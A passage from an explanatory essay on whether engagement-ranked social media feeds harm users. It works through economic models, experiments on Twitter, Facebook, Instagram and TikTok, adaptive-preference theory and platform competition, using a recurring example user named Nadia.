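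Ranking by engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose no clip hooks Nadia more than one time in ten, every kind of clip is worth between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best possible feed would hold her for six clips. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, she would lose at most about 0.8 of a possible gain of about 6 if she got the most engaging feed instead. They compare this kind of content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

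A platform can look for signs of which kind it has. It could ask people after a visit how satisfied they are. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with the length of the visit if *q* is greater than *p*, and eventually falls if *p* is greater than *q*. It could also check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit. Asking users how much of their time they regret would give a measure of *p*, but a platform shouldn't just try to reduce that number to zero. With the lively commentator, Nadia does best when she watches one clip more than she wanted, and regretted time would also fall to zero if everyone stopped using the app.

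Letting people choose from several clips doesn't necessarily put the reflective self in charge. If each preview has a one in five chance of hooking Nadia, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five previews will hook her. More previews give her reflective self better options but make it less likely to do the choosing. In most cases Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, a platform that wanted longer visits would offer more choices than was best for the user. They also found a case where it would offer too few, because a user with more to choose from becomes pickier and leaves sooner.

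In the model, Nadia's reflective self knows how likely she is to get hooked and opens the app only when a visit is worthwhile on average. The feed can therefore give her less than another feed would, but on average it never leaves her worse off than having no feed. In real life, she may misjudge her chance of getting hooked. If *p* is 0.875 and she thinks it is 0.5, she expects a gain of 4, opens the app, watches seven clips too many and loses 2. The model also leaves out habit formation, because its parameters don't depend on what she has watched before. Finally, it assumes that the reflective self is the real one, though someone who plans a week of improving documentaries may have a better week if she gives in to the chess.

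### Teaching the feed

A user who knows that her feed learns from her might try to teach it, for instance by refusing to open posts where people are quarrelling. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to plan for this to be worth doing. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to open an item, but her impulsive self decides how long to spend on it.

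Suppose that a quarrel holds Nadia's attention for twenty minutes and gives her a reward of 8, while a documentary holds it for ten minutes and gives her a reward of 10. The platform tries to maximise the time she spends on it, so it will keep sending quarrels if she opens them all. If she opens every documentary, the platform gains by switching to them only when she opens fewer than half of the quarrels, because quarrels opened half the time also average ten minutes. But she gives up a reward of 8 each time she refuses a quarrel.

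Her task also depends on other users. The platform starts with a guess about her, which it bases on what people in general are like, and revises the guess as she responds. If enough people share her tastes and refuse quarrels, it will offer documentaries from the start. If most people are happy with quarrels, it will start with those, and she will have to refuse one to show that she is different. Write *r* for the reward from each kind of item. Refusing is then worthwhile only if her planning horizon, the number of interactions she effectively takes into account, is longer than

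$$\frac{r_{\text{better}}}{r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{tempting}}}.$$

With rewards of 10 for a documentary and 8 for a quarrel, Nadia needs to look five interactions ahead. She gives up 8 now by skipping a quarrel and gains 2 each time the platform later sends a documentary instead, so she needs four documentaries to make up the loss. If the quarrels were worth 9.5 to her, she would need to look twenty interactions ahead. The smaller the difference in value, the further ahead she must look for skipping quarrels to be worthwhile. If her horizon is too short, she opens all the quarrels, and her loss grows with each one. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its own objective.

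A button that takes a little effort to press can help. Suppose pressing it takes Nadia 1 unit of effort and signals to the platform that she dislikes what it has sent. She can then show her tastes without refusing every quarrel, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. X's "not interested" button could work like this, as long as people press it and X acts on it.

Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item will be and that the platform knows how users with each set of tastes behave. The model also leaves out the people who make the posts, who might respond to what the platform promotes. Nadia's reflective self may also not be in control when she decides whether to open the next quarrel at one in the morning.

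### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Both models assume that people sometimes engage with things they don't want. In February 2023, outside researchers tested how often Twitter's ranking showed people such things. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

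One question was whether users wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average). But among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices.

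This is mixed evidence for the view. Overall, Twitter's ranking did not fill people's feeds with tweets they would rather not see, but it did for politics, where people reply to posts that annoy them, as Nadia does. The ranking's small overall advantage is also less than one might expect, given that it greatly increases the time people spend on Twitter. People were asked about single tweets, so in the terms of the two-selves model, their answers come closest to measuring *v*, the value of an item. The answers are little evidence of whether someone wanted to read forty tweets, so a feed could score well on every tweet and still keep people up too late.

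The researchers compared only the first ten tweets in each feed. Their volunteers, who had to install a browser extension, were younger and more often Democrats than Americans in general. The ranking has also changed since then. Epstein's more recent study of X users suggests that the problem persists, although it examined users' values rather than which tweets they wanted to see.

### Bonuses and locks

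Ratings show what people say they want. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether people would act on those wants. Economists divide addiction into habit formation, where using something now makes a person use more of it later, and self-control problems like Nadia's at one in the morning.

In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half thought they used their phones too much, and about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by over a fifth. But about 42 percent didn't want to change it at all.

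To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If they had been responding only to the money, their use should have returned to normal.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits on each app that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use this feature, but 89 percent did, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. The effect didn't wear off, as it would have if people had used the feature only because it was new. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were content with how much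 they scrolled.

A habit is not necessarily bad. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song explain in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, that it may reflect learning or an investment that pays off later. Nadia's skill at following chess would be an example. But a habit makes a self-control problem worse, because watching a clip she regrets tonight makes her more likely to watch another tomorrow. Using an economic model fitted to the results, the researchers estimate that people would use these apps 31 percent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems.

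The excess varied widely around that average. It was under ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over a hundred for 13 percent. The estimate also depends on the model, since the limits themselves reduced use by only 22 minutes. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, so some may have set looser limits than they needed. Their underestimates are also a reason to doubt the two-selves model's assumption that people open an app only when a visit will be worth it.

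The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the pandemic had just begun, although the researchers found little sign that it affected the results much. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, and fewer would probably have set them without that help. Short videos have become far more common since 2020. Perhaps the most important limitation for judging feeds is that the experiment measured whole apps and didn't vary how they ranked posts. Engagement ranking may account for some of the 48 minutes, but so may messages, notifications or having a phone by the bed.

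### Weeks off Facebook and Instagram

Other experiments have paid people to leave a platform altogether. In the best known of the earlier ones, published in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and others paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Staying off Facebook improved an overall index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, but Meta could not block the results. The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least fifteen minutes a day. A random 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest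 were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away.

Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. This is roughly as if four people in a hundred had gone from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of what the average psychological treatment achieves. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

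Two groups seemed to benefit more than others. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24, whose score improved by 0.111. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need to be tested in another experiment.

Phone records from some participants help explain why the effects are small. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. If all of these were equally bad for people, it would find almost no effect. The 2020 study reported a larger shift to offline life, but it relied on what people said they did.

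Fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited completed the experiment, and everyone who did was willing to leave for $25 a week. They may have been unusually ready for a break. They also knew they were in an experiment on leaving social media, which may have affected their answers, although the control group knew this too. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* that the same break had little or no effect on people's political views. So time away can improve people's mood a little without noticeably changing their political opinions, although these are only a small part of what a feed might change.

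*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* describes a weaker design. The researchers observed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then offered them an optional week's break from five platforms and tracked changes within each person. Those who took the break probably did so because they expected it to help, and anyone who starts a break at a bad moment will tend to feel better a week later anyway. Only a randomly chosen comparison group can separate these effects from those of the break.

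People can get some benefit from cutting back without quitting completely. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people who were paid to cut back improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits improved the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Cutting back by an hour did about as much good as four weeks off Facebook had done in the earlier study. That would make sense if the harm comes mostly from time people didn't want to spend, but the two studies used different measures, so the match may be a coincidence.

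### Paying to keep something that lowers one's mood

People want a lot of money to leave Facebook, which is odd if leaving makes them slightly happier. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus (value minus price). They put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American social media users.

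These two figures are compatible because one covers all of people's use and the other only the excess. Suppose each of Nadia's first forty minutes on the feed is worth 10p more to her than the best alternative, and each of the next twenty is worth 5p less. She gains £4 and loses £1, so the feed leaves her £3 better off. She would want £3 to give it up for the evening, and would also pay up to £1 for a lock that closed it after forty minutes.

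But this doesn't explain why people would feel better after giving up the platform altogether, since Nadia would lose £3 by doing that. One possible reason is that people want things other than a good mood. A woman may keep Facebook to hear about her sister's illness, and she would be right to want the news even though it makes her anxious. She is better off with Facebook if we measure welfare by what people want, but she may be worse off if we measure it by pleasure.

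Someone may also name too high a price, even by her own standards, because she is craving the app or can't imagine how she would fill her evenings without it. And the price depends on everyone else staying on the app, as the students' answers about TikTok showed.

The figures may also describe different people. The 2025 experiment did not include anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave Facebook. Such people may account for much of the platform's estimated value, and leaving could well have been unpleasant for them. The experiment can't show whether it would have been, because it has no data on them without Facebook.

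### The price after a month away

People who had spent four weeks off Facebook in the 2020 study put a lower price on it afterwards than people who had stayed on it. The time away may have corrected a mistake, because they now knew what life without Facebook was like, while the others were still guessing. If so, their later price deserves more trust.

A fading habit would lower the price too. The people whom Allcott, Gentzkow and Song had paid to cut back were still using their phones less six weeks after the payments stopped, which could have happened without their learning anything. A pianist who hasn't played for a year may offer less for a piano than she would have when she was practising every day. She may have discovered that she never much liked playing, or she may just have lost the skill that made it enjoyable. Similarly, someone who has spent a month off Facebook may value it less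 just because she no longer understands her friends' jokes.

The fall in price shows that how much people value a platform depends on how much they have used it lately. Asking only current users will therefore give a higher estimate of the platform's value than if some of them had recently taken a break, but the fall in price doesn't show which estimate is right.

Researchers could learn more by asking people, before they leave the app, what price they expect to name when the month is over. If Nadia expects to want £20 to stay away for another month and then wants only £10, she may have been wrong about the app, or she may have misjudged how good her evenings would be without it or how quickly her habit would fade. Allcott and colleagues found that people give little thought to how habits form, so a wrong forecast alone would not show that she had been wrong about the app.

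## The test of a sub-optimal equilibrium

People who have just spent a month off Facebook want less money to stay away than people who never stopped using it. Both groups may be content to carry on as they are. So a person might be able to settle into life with or without the app, want no change in either case, and be worse off in one of them.

This suggests a test. An influence on people's wants harms their welfare if it moves them into, or keeps them in, a stable state that is worse, by a standard they accept, than another state they could reach. A state is stable if nobody has a reason to leave it on their own. Economists call such a state an equilibrium, and call it sub-optimal if a better state is within reach. The test has no established name, but economists have made arguments of this kind about cigarettes, advertising and social media. These arguments differ over what the standard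 should be.

The test can be applied without assuming, as Braithwaite did, that people's earlier tastes are the right ones. A teacher who gives a boy a taste for novels passes unless the boy ends up with a life he himself would rate below the one he could have had. It also doesn't matter how the influence worked, so even an open and honest influence can fail.

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker came close to stating the test in this form in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He suggested that an advertisement might be illegitimate if it holds people in a sub-optimal state that would not have been stable without it. He expected advertisements for harmless products to pass this test and thought cigarette advertisements might fail it. He found Braithwaite's approach unconvincing because people's tastes also adapt to new products that nobody objects to, and he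 saw no reason to accept that change while condemning a change caused by an advertisement.

### Tastes that adapt

Von Weizsäcker compared judging welfare by wants that change with people's circumstances to measuring a table with a ruler whose length changes with the table's. Such a ruler might still be useful to someone who knew how it changed. He first tried to work this out in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), for a world with only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that many theorists thought the result would not extend to more goods and that nobody followed it up, and he extends it himself.

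He assumed that tastes are adaptive, meaning that people value what they have more than they would if they had something else. A woman in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. But someone used to Berlin may prefer Berlin while someone used to Paris prefers Paris.

An improvement path is a series of changes, each of which a person prefers to staying put, given her tastes at the time. If her tastes change along the way, the path could lead her back to where she started. Von Weizsäcker proved that, under certain conditions, this can't happen to someone with adaptive tastes. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he states that improvement paths never return to their starting point if and only if tastes are adaptive.

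He gives a simple version of the reasoning for the case where we can measure how much a person gets out of each situation. Write *U(x; q)* for what she gets out of situation *x* when she has tastes *q*, and suppose that she gets the most out of any situation once she is used to it. If she moves from *x*₀ to *x*₁ to *x*₂, and *q*₀, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the tastes she forms in each, then

$$U(x_0;q_0)<U(x_1;q_0)\le U(x_1;q_1)<U(x_2;q_1)\le U(x_2;q_2)$$

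Each "<" is a change she wanted, and each "≤" is the effect of getting used to it. The total only rises, so she can't return to *x*₀. This version of the proof compares enjoyment across different tastes, which Dixit and Norman thought meaningless. The full proof avoids the comparison but needs other assumptions, including that people always want more of every good and that a small change in the goods never abruptly reverses a preference.

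### How small improvements can end badly

The theorem seems to rule out one worry about feeds, that a series of attractive small steps could take Nadia somewhere she likes less than the place she began. If she ended up preferring her starting point, going back would be one more improvement and would complete a circle. But the theorem is about goods that come in any quantity. Von Weizsäcker himself gives an example with three separate options in which tastes are adaptive and the circle appears anyway. Here it is with Nadia's evenings:

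| What Nadia is used to | Her favourite | Her second choice | Her last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | Chess | Documentaries | Quarrels |
| Chess | Quarrels | Chess | Documentaries |
| Quarrels | Documentaries | Quarrels | Chess |

Suppose a user starts by watching documentaries. The feed offers her chess, which she prefers to documentaries, and after some months of chess it offers her quarrels, which she prefers to chess. Once she is used to quarrels, she would rather watch documentaries again. If they are one tap away, she returns to them and the cycle repeats. But suppose the feed only offers videos similar to what she has been watching, and documentaries resemble chess but not quarrels. The only alternative she sees is chess, which she now ranks last, so she stays with quarrels. She welcomed each change, yet she prefers documentaries to quarrels now, and she would have preferred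 them at the start too.

Von Weizsäcker offered the example to show why his theorem needs its assumptions, not to describe real people. The example also requires that Nadia doesn't search for a documentary herself.

An outside push seems a more likely way to end up in a sub-optimal equilibrium. Von Weizsäcker describes a consumer with two stable states under the same budget, separated by what he calls a watershed. Suppose that Nadia spends an hour on the feed each evening. If she spends less than 25 minutes of it quarrelling, she gradually loses interest and settles at 10 minutes, but if she spends more than 25, she gets drawn in and settles at 45. She has settled at 10 when an election fills her feed with politics for three weeks and raises her quarrelling to 30 minutes. After the election the feed goes back to normal, but she is past the watershed and drifts up to 45. A weaker push, to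 20 minutes, would have had no lasting effect. An advertiser who knew where the watershed lay could run a short campaign and profit from it for years.

The feed can also help keep a person in the state she is already in. In *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, an interview by Rand and Hendrix (2025), the Cornell doctoral student Cristiana Firullo describes using Instagram while she had an eating disorder. She opened it for entertainment and got videos about exercise and healthy recipes. She hypothesises that obsessive viewing sends the ranking a stronger signal than ordinary enjoyment does, so the ranking supplies more of the same, which strengthens the obsession. No single smoothie recipe is harmful enough for a moderator to remove, and she thinks the harm comes from the combination. This is one person's experience and a proposed mechanism, but it has the structure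 the test requires, since she kept watching videos she had not come for and did not want.

### Which changes the test can judge

Suppose the feed has led Nadia to stop spending her evenings watching documentaries. We can ask whether she prefers those evenings or the ones she has now, judging first by her old tastes and then by her current ones.

| The change | Her old tastes favour | Her new tastes favour | Is it a harm? |
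|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries to quarrels | Documentaries | Documentaries | Yes |
| Documentaries to chess | Documentaries | Chess | The test can't say |
| Documentaries to travel videos | Travel videos | Documentaries | The test can't say |

The quarrels are a harm because Nadia's earlier and present tastes both favour the documentaries, so we don't have to decide which tastes count. If both had favoured the quarrels, the change would have been a gain. But someone who believes in revealed preference will ask why Nadia doesn't go back. Suppose that by her present tastes an evening of documentaries is worth 6 to her and an evening of quarrels 4, but that she would be restless for the first fourteen evenings without quarrels and get only 1 from each. If she went back, she would lose 3 on each of those evenings, or 42 in all, and then gain 2 on every evening afterwards. She would break even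 after another 21 evenings.

If she expects to use the app for years, the documentaries are better and within reach. She may stay with the quarrels because she thinks the restlessness will never end, or because she can't hold out for two weeks, as von Weizsäcker thought many smokers could not without help. The evidence on habit and self-control suggests that such failures are common. If she is going to delete the app in a month, she is right not to bother switching, and whatever keeps her with the quarrels for that month does her no harm by this test, though the original push still harmed her.

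In the chess case, Nadia would prefer whichever evenings had formed her tastes, so the test doesn't settle which are better unless she accepts some further standard. Von Weizsäcker proposed ranking one state above another if an improvement path leads to it from the other and none leads back. Ranking the two stable states in his diagram requires this standard, because a person used to the worse one prefers it to anything else she can currently afford. To get out, she would have to borrow to exceed her budget for a while, so that each step was an improvement, and repay the debt after her tastes had changed.

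Nadia could borrow time from a friend, who does her washing-up for a month while she spends her evenings on chess. With the extra time, she prefers each week to the one before, and by the end she likes chess enough to keep playing even while she does the friend's washing-up in return. If no such arrangement could lead her back to documentaries, von Weizsäcker would say that chess is better for her.

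The test assumes that people prefer a path of improvements to standing still, even when they know that it will change their tastes. Von Weizsäcker considered this assumption undemanding. But a person might reasonably refuse a first free bet because she expects to enjoy every step towards becoming a gambler. People may also be unable to apply the test to their own situation. Von Weizsäcker observed that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and guessed that the three systems are not equally good. If so, two of the three countries would gain by switching, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone could convince them.

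In the travel video case, being used to one option makes Nadia want the other. Von Weizsäcker called such tastes anti-adaptive and associated them with people who like change for its own sake. The switch is a gain by her old tastes but a loss by her new ones. If she can switch freely, neither state is stable, and she may be happy alternating between them.

### An app that everyone would pay to be rid of

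So far, Nadia has stayed in the worse state because of a bad forecast, a lack of willpower or a feed that hides the way out. The collective version of the test needs none of these. It needs only that what people get from an app depends on who else is using it. Suppose that Nadia and her fellow students all value their options as follows:

| | Everyone else is on the app | Everyone else is off it |
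|---|---|---|
| **Nadia is on the app** | 2 | 3 |
| **Nadia is off the app** | 0 | 4 |

If the others are all on the app, Nadia gets 2 by using it and 0 by leaving, so she uses it. If the others are all off it, she gets 4 by staying off and 3 by joining, so she stays off. The others face the same payoffs, so it is stable for everyone to use the app and also stable for no one to use it, but they are all better off when no one does.

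Someone who wanted Nadia to leave by herself would have to pay her 2 to make up for the loss. Yet she would pay up to 2 for everyone to leave, because that would take her from 2 to 4. The first figure compares life on the app with life as the only person without it, which the app itself has made worse. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using the app when a share *X* of the others use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what she gets without it. The two measures are then

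$$\text{value of access}=u(1,X)-u(0,X),\qquad \text{value of the app's existence}=u(1,X)-u(0,0)$$

With everyone else on the app, they come to 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − 4 = −2.

The students also have a watershed. If the values in the table change linearly with *X*, the share of other students on the app, then using it gives 3 − *X* and staying off gives 4 − 4*X*. These are equal when *X* is one-third. A campaign that signs up slightly more than a third of the students will bring in everyone else without further effort, while a pledge to quit will collapse unless about two-thirds leave at once.

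Nobody's tastes have to change in this story. Nadia ranks the four outcomes the same way throughout, and if she comes to want the app, it is because her friends joined. The collective version therefore avoids the argument over old and new tastes, but the harm it describes is not, strictly, a change in preferences.

A small change in the numbers makes the problem harder to solve. If joining alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because Nadia would be the only student who knew the latest jokes, she would use the app whatever the others did, and so would everyone else. They would all still prefer nobody using the app (worth 4) to everybody using it (worth 2), but the first outcome would no longer be stable, so a pledge to quit would need enforcement. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

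### TikTok and Instagram on campus

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues describe experiments on TikTok and Instagram designed to measure both these values. They recruited students in the summer of 2023 through a student survey company. The main analysis covers 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram.

Each user answered three sets of questions about giving up the platform for four weeks. In the first, only that student would leave. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participants at the university to leave in return for payment. In the third, the student chose whether everyone, including the student, would leave or stay. The researchers raised or lowered the sum on offer until they had narrowed each answer to a $20 range. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers said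 they would carry out some of the choices. The table shows the average values, which are negative where students would pay to have the platform gone.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after the others have been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part, as valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone taking part, as valued by non-users | −$65 | −$39 |

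The value changes sign between the top rows and the bottom rows, as in Nadia's example. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and the value stayed clearly positive even when everyone would lose them, so students were not simply objecting to technology. According to The Hamilton Project, among users who wished their platform did not exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

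Users differ widely around these averages. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would have to be paid about $10 to agree to it. The example with Nadia assumed that everyone gains when all users leave the app. On a real campus some people lose, so calling the present state worse requires adding up gains and losses across people, and not everyone accepts that standard.

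The second row of the table also suggests that many students are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Students still valued TikTok at $39 when most of the other participants might be leaving it. The researchers conclude that helping people to coordinate might not be enough, and mention that some students may enjoy being among the few with access.

The mass departure never took place. The researchers had said it would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they fell far short. They admit that their wording came close to deceiving people. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a mass departure at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. The registry entry for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* describes the TikTok scenarios as hypothetical.

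Before the pricing began, only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might require them to leave the platform. Some of the others refused because they feared missing out. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The main figures therefore probably overstate how widespread the problem is, though it is not confined to volunteers.

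Another possible flaw is that, of the three sets of questions, only the third could record a negative value. To check this, the researchers assigned the lowest possible value, −$210, to everyone who had asked for no payment to leave on their own. Access to TikTok was still worth $38 on average and Instagram $19, so the change of sign remains.

A puzzle remains in the TikTok answers. Although 60 percent of users would pay for a shared four-week break, only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a holiday from it with their friends, which is a milder wish than wanting it never to have existed. (Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the idea.)

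### Whether competition gets people out

If a feed leaves its users worse off than they could be, a rival could presumably win them over with a better one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a strong version of this claim in an online discussion about Facebook. He thought such services would eventually maximise total welfare and then take their share efficiently, for instance by charging users, and that the only question was how long this would take. He accepted that Facebook had probably got worse as it tried to make more money, but he expected concern for its public image, and engineers who wanted to do some good, to push it to improve.

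The economic idea behind this is sound. Suppose that the quarrels in Nadia's feed earn the platform an extra 1p an evening from advertisers and cost her 3p in lost enjoyment. The platform could remove them and charge her 2p, and both would be 1p better off. As long as such waste remains, somebody can make money by removing it.

Another participant replied that many standard models, including the textbook model of monopoly, have equilibria that don't maximise welfare. Competition could cure monopoly, but the collective trap is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument, because part of the harm falls on people who don't use the app, and a company gains nothing by making life better for people who aren't its customers. The Hamilton Project points out that a company can even attract users by making life without the app worse. For example, TikTok hides the comments on videos from people without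 an account, and X hides full threads. The Hamilton Project doubts that splitting the market among more platforms would, by itself, free people from such traps.

Christiano's argument also requires Nadia to know that the quarrels cost her 3p. If she doesn't, she won't pay 2p to be rid of them. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) and a revised model, *Addictive Platform Design* (2026), study the effects of competition when some users are unaware of such costs.

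In the model, a large established platform competes with a smaller one. Each chooses how much harmful content to show, meaning content that makes users stay longer but leaves them worse off. Revenue rises with the time users spend. At any level of harmful content, the larger platform is better for every user, for example because it has more data. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose one platform or neither, while naive users ignore it. Neither platform can tell the two types of user apart.

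Suppose that, with no harmful content, the larger platform is worth 6 to a user and the smaller one 4, and that each loses 1 for every tenth of its content that is harmful. The time users stay rises linearly from ten minutes if nothing is harmful to thirty if everything is. Naive users always choose the larger platform. The table shows the average welfare of all users with and without the smaller platform, calculated from these invented numbers.

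| Share of users who are rational | Larger platform alone | Both platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| 40% | 0 | About −1.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 4 |

When only 20 percent of users are rational, the larger platform earns the most by showing only harmful content and keeping the naive users. The smaller platform gets the rational users. Because they have nowhere else to go, it can make 40 percent of its content harmful, which leaves them no better off than with no platform. A better rival would not help them, because it would add harmful content until they again gained nothing from using it.

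When 60 percent of users are rational, the larger platform has to keep them. Without a rival, it can make 60 percent of its content harmful before they quit. With a rival that could offer them 4, it has to cut that share to 20 percent, which also benefits the naive users.

The middle row is the surprising one. Without a rival, the larger platform finds it worthwhile to limit harmful content enough to keep all users. With a rival, it would have to cut harmful content to 20 percent to keep them all, and it earns more by keeping only the naive users. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because at least one platform would always want to change its own in response to the other's. In equilibrium, both platforms choose at random, and the larger one shows only harmful content about 78 percent of the time. Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that users are better off when they are all on the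 larger platform than in any equilibrium where some have moved to the smaller one.

Helping a smaller platform compete can therefore make users worse off. Suppose that 55 of 100 users are rational and 45 are naive. If the larger platform keeps harmful content at 20 percent, all 100 users stay for fourteen minutes each, or 1,400 minutes in total. If it kept only the naive users, for thirty minutes each, it would get 1,350. So it keeps everyone, and each user gets a benefit of 4. Suppose a law then forces it to share data, which raises the smaller platform's value to users from 4 to 5. To keep everyone, the larger platform would have to cut harmful content to 10 percent and would get only 1,200 minutes, so it mostly targets the naive users instead. The average benefit falls from 4 to about 2.3 for rational users and to about −1.2 for naive users.

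Christiano's conclusion holds in one part of the theory. Banchio and colleagues show that if neither platform has an advantage and enough users are rational, the platforms compete to reduce harmful content until neither shows any. But any advantage, however small, prevents this outcome. They also cite evidence that up to 60 percent of social media users have trouble with self-control, which they treat as a sign of how common naive users are.

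The model holds the share of naive users fixed, whereas Christiano was thinking about the long run, in which people might learn. If they do, that share falls, the market moves down the table, and competition starts to help. More awareness can also give the larger platform the whole market, because it then profits from behaving well enough to keep everyone. Banchio and colleagues worry that this could discourage new companies from entering. The model also takes as given which content is harmful and assumes that its measure of users' true welfare is correct. It shows how a bad state can survive competition, but not that today's platforms are in one.

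Personalisation makes the outlook worse for naive users. In the bottom row of the table, they do well only because the platform can't separate them from the rational ones. Banchio and colleagues note that a platform which can sort users into groups will play the same game separately within each group, and they cite work, including Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), which found that personalised ranking can increase engagement while reducing welfare. A feed that has learned how Nadia behaves late at night may in effect put her in a group with few rational users. She would then be in the top row, even if many rational users were on the same app.

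## Which preferences should judge the change

The test of a sub-optimal equilibrium does not settle whether Nadia's switch to chess harmed her, because her spring tastes favour documentaries and her summer tastes favour chess. Dixit and Norman could use either set of tastes because the monopolist's campaign failed the test on both, but Nadia's case requires a choice between them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced the same problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he explains that he struggled with the decision for over a decade, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change what he valued. He could not tell whether to decide by the values he had or by those he would acquire.

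### The earlier self

The best argument for judging by Nadia's spring tastes is that the feed did not shape them. If a company were judged by whether its customers were satisfied after it had changed their tastes, it could pass by changing those tastes enough.

But a past want can stop counting towards what is good for someone. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician in a band, but she has completely abandoned that wish and is committed to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It would be odd to tell her that the band is better for her because she used to want it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which someone had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer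 care about, although Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about his argument.

If Parfit was right, Nadia has no reason in the summer to go back to documentaries just because she once preferred them. The feed may still have harmed her by changing her mind. In the spring, when she still cared about documentaries, she may have had good reason to avoid anything that would make her stop. Blandine's case is easy partly because nobody caused her change of heart. If the university had secretly worked on her for years to put her off music, her old ambition would seem to deserve more respect.

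### The later self

The later self has to live with the result and usually knows more about it. Thaler and Sunstein used this idea to decide which nudges a government may use. By their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is acceptable if the person would be glad of it afterwards, when thinking clearly and with all the relevant evidence. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to be child-free into adopting. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge, but only because the nudge changed his values.

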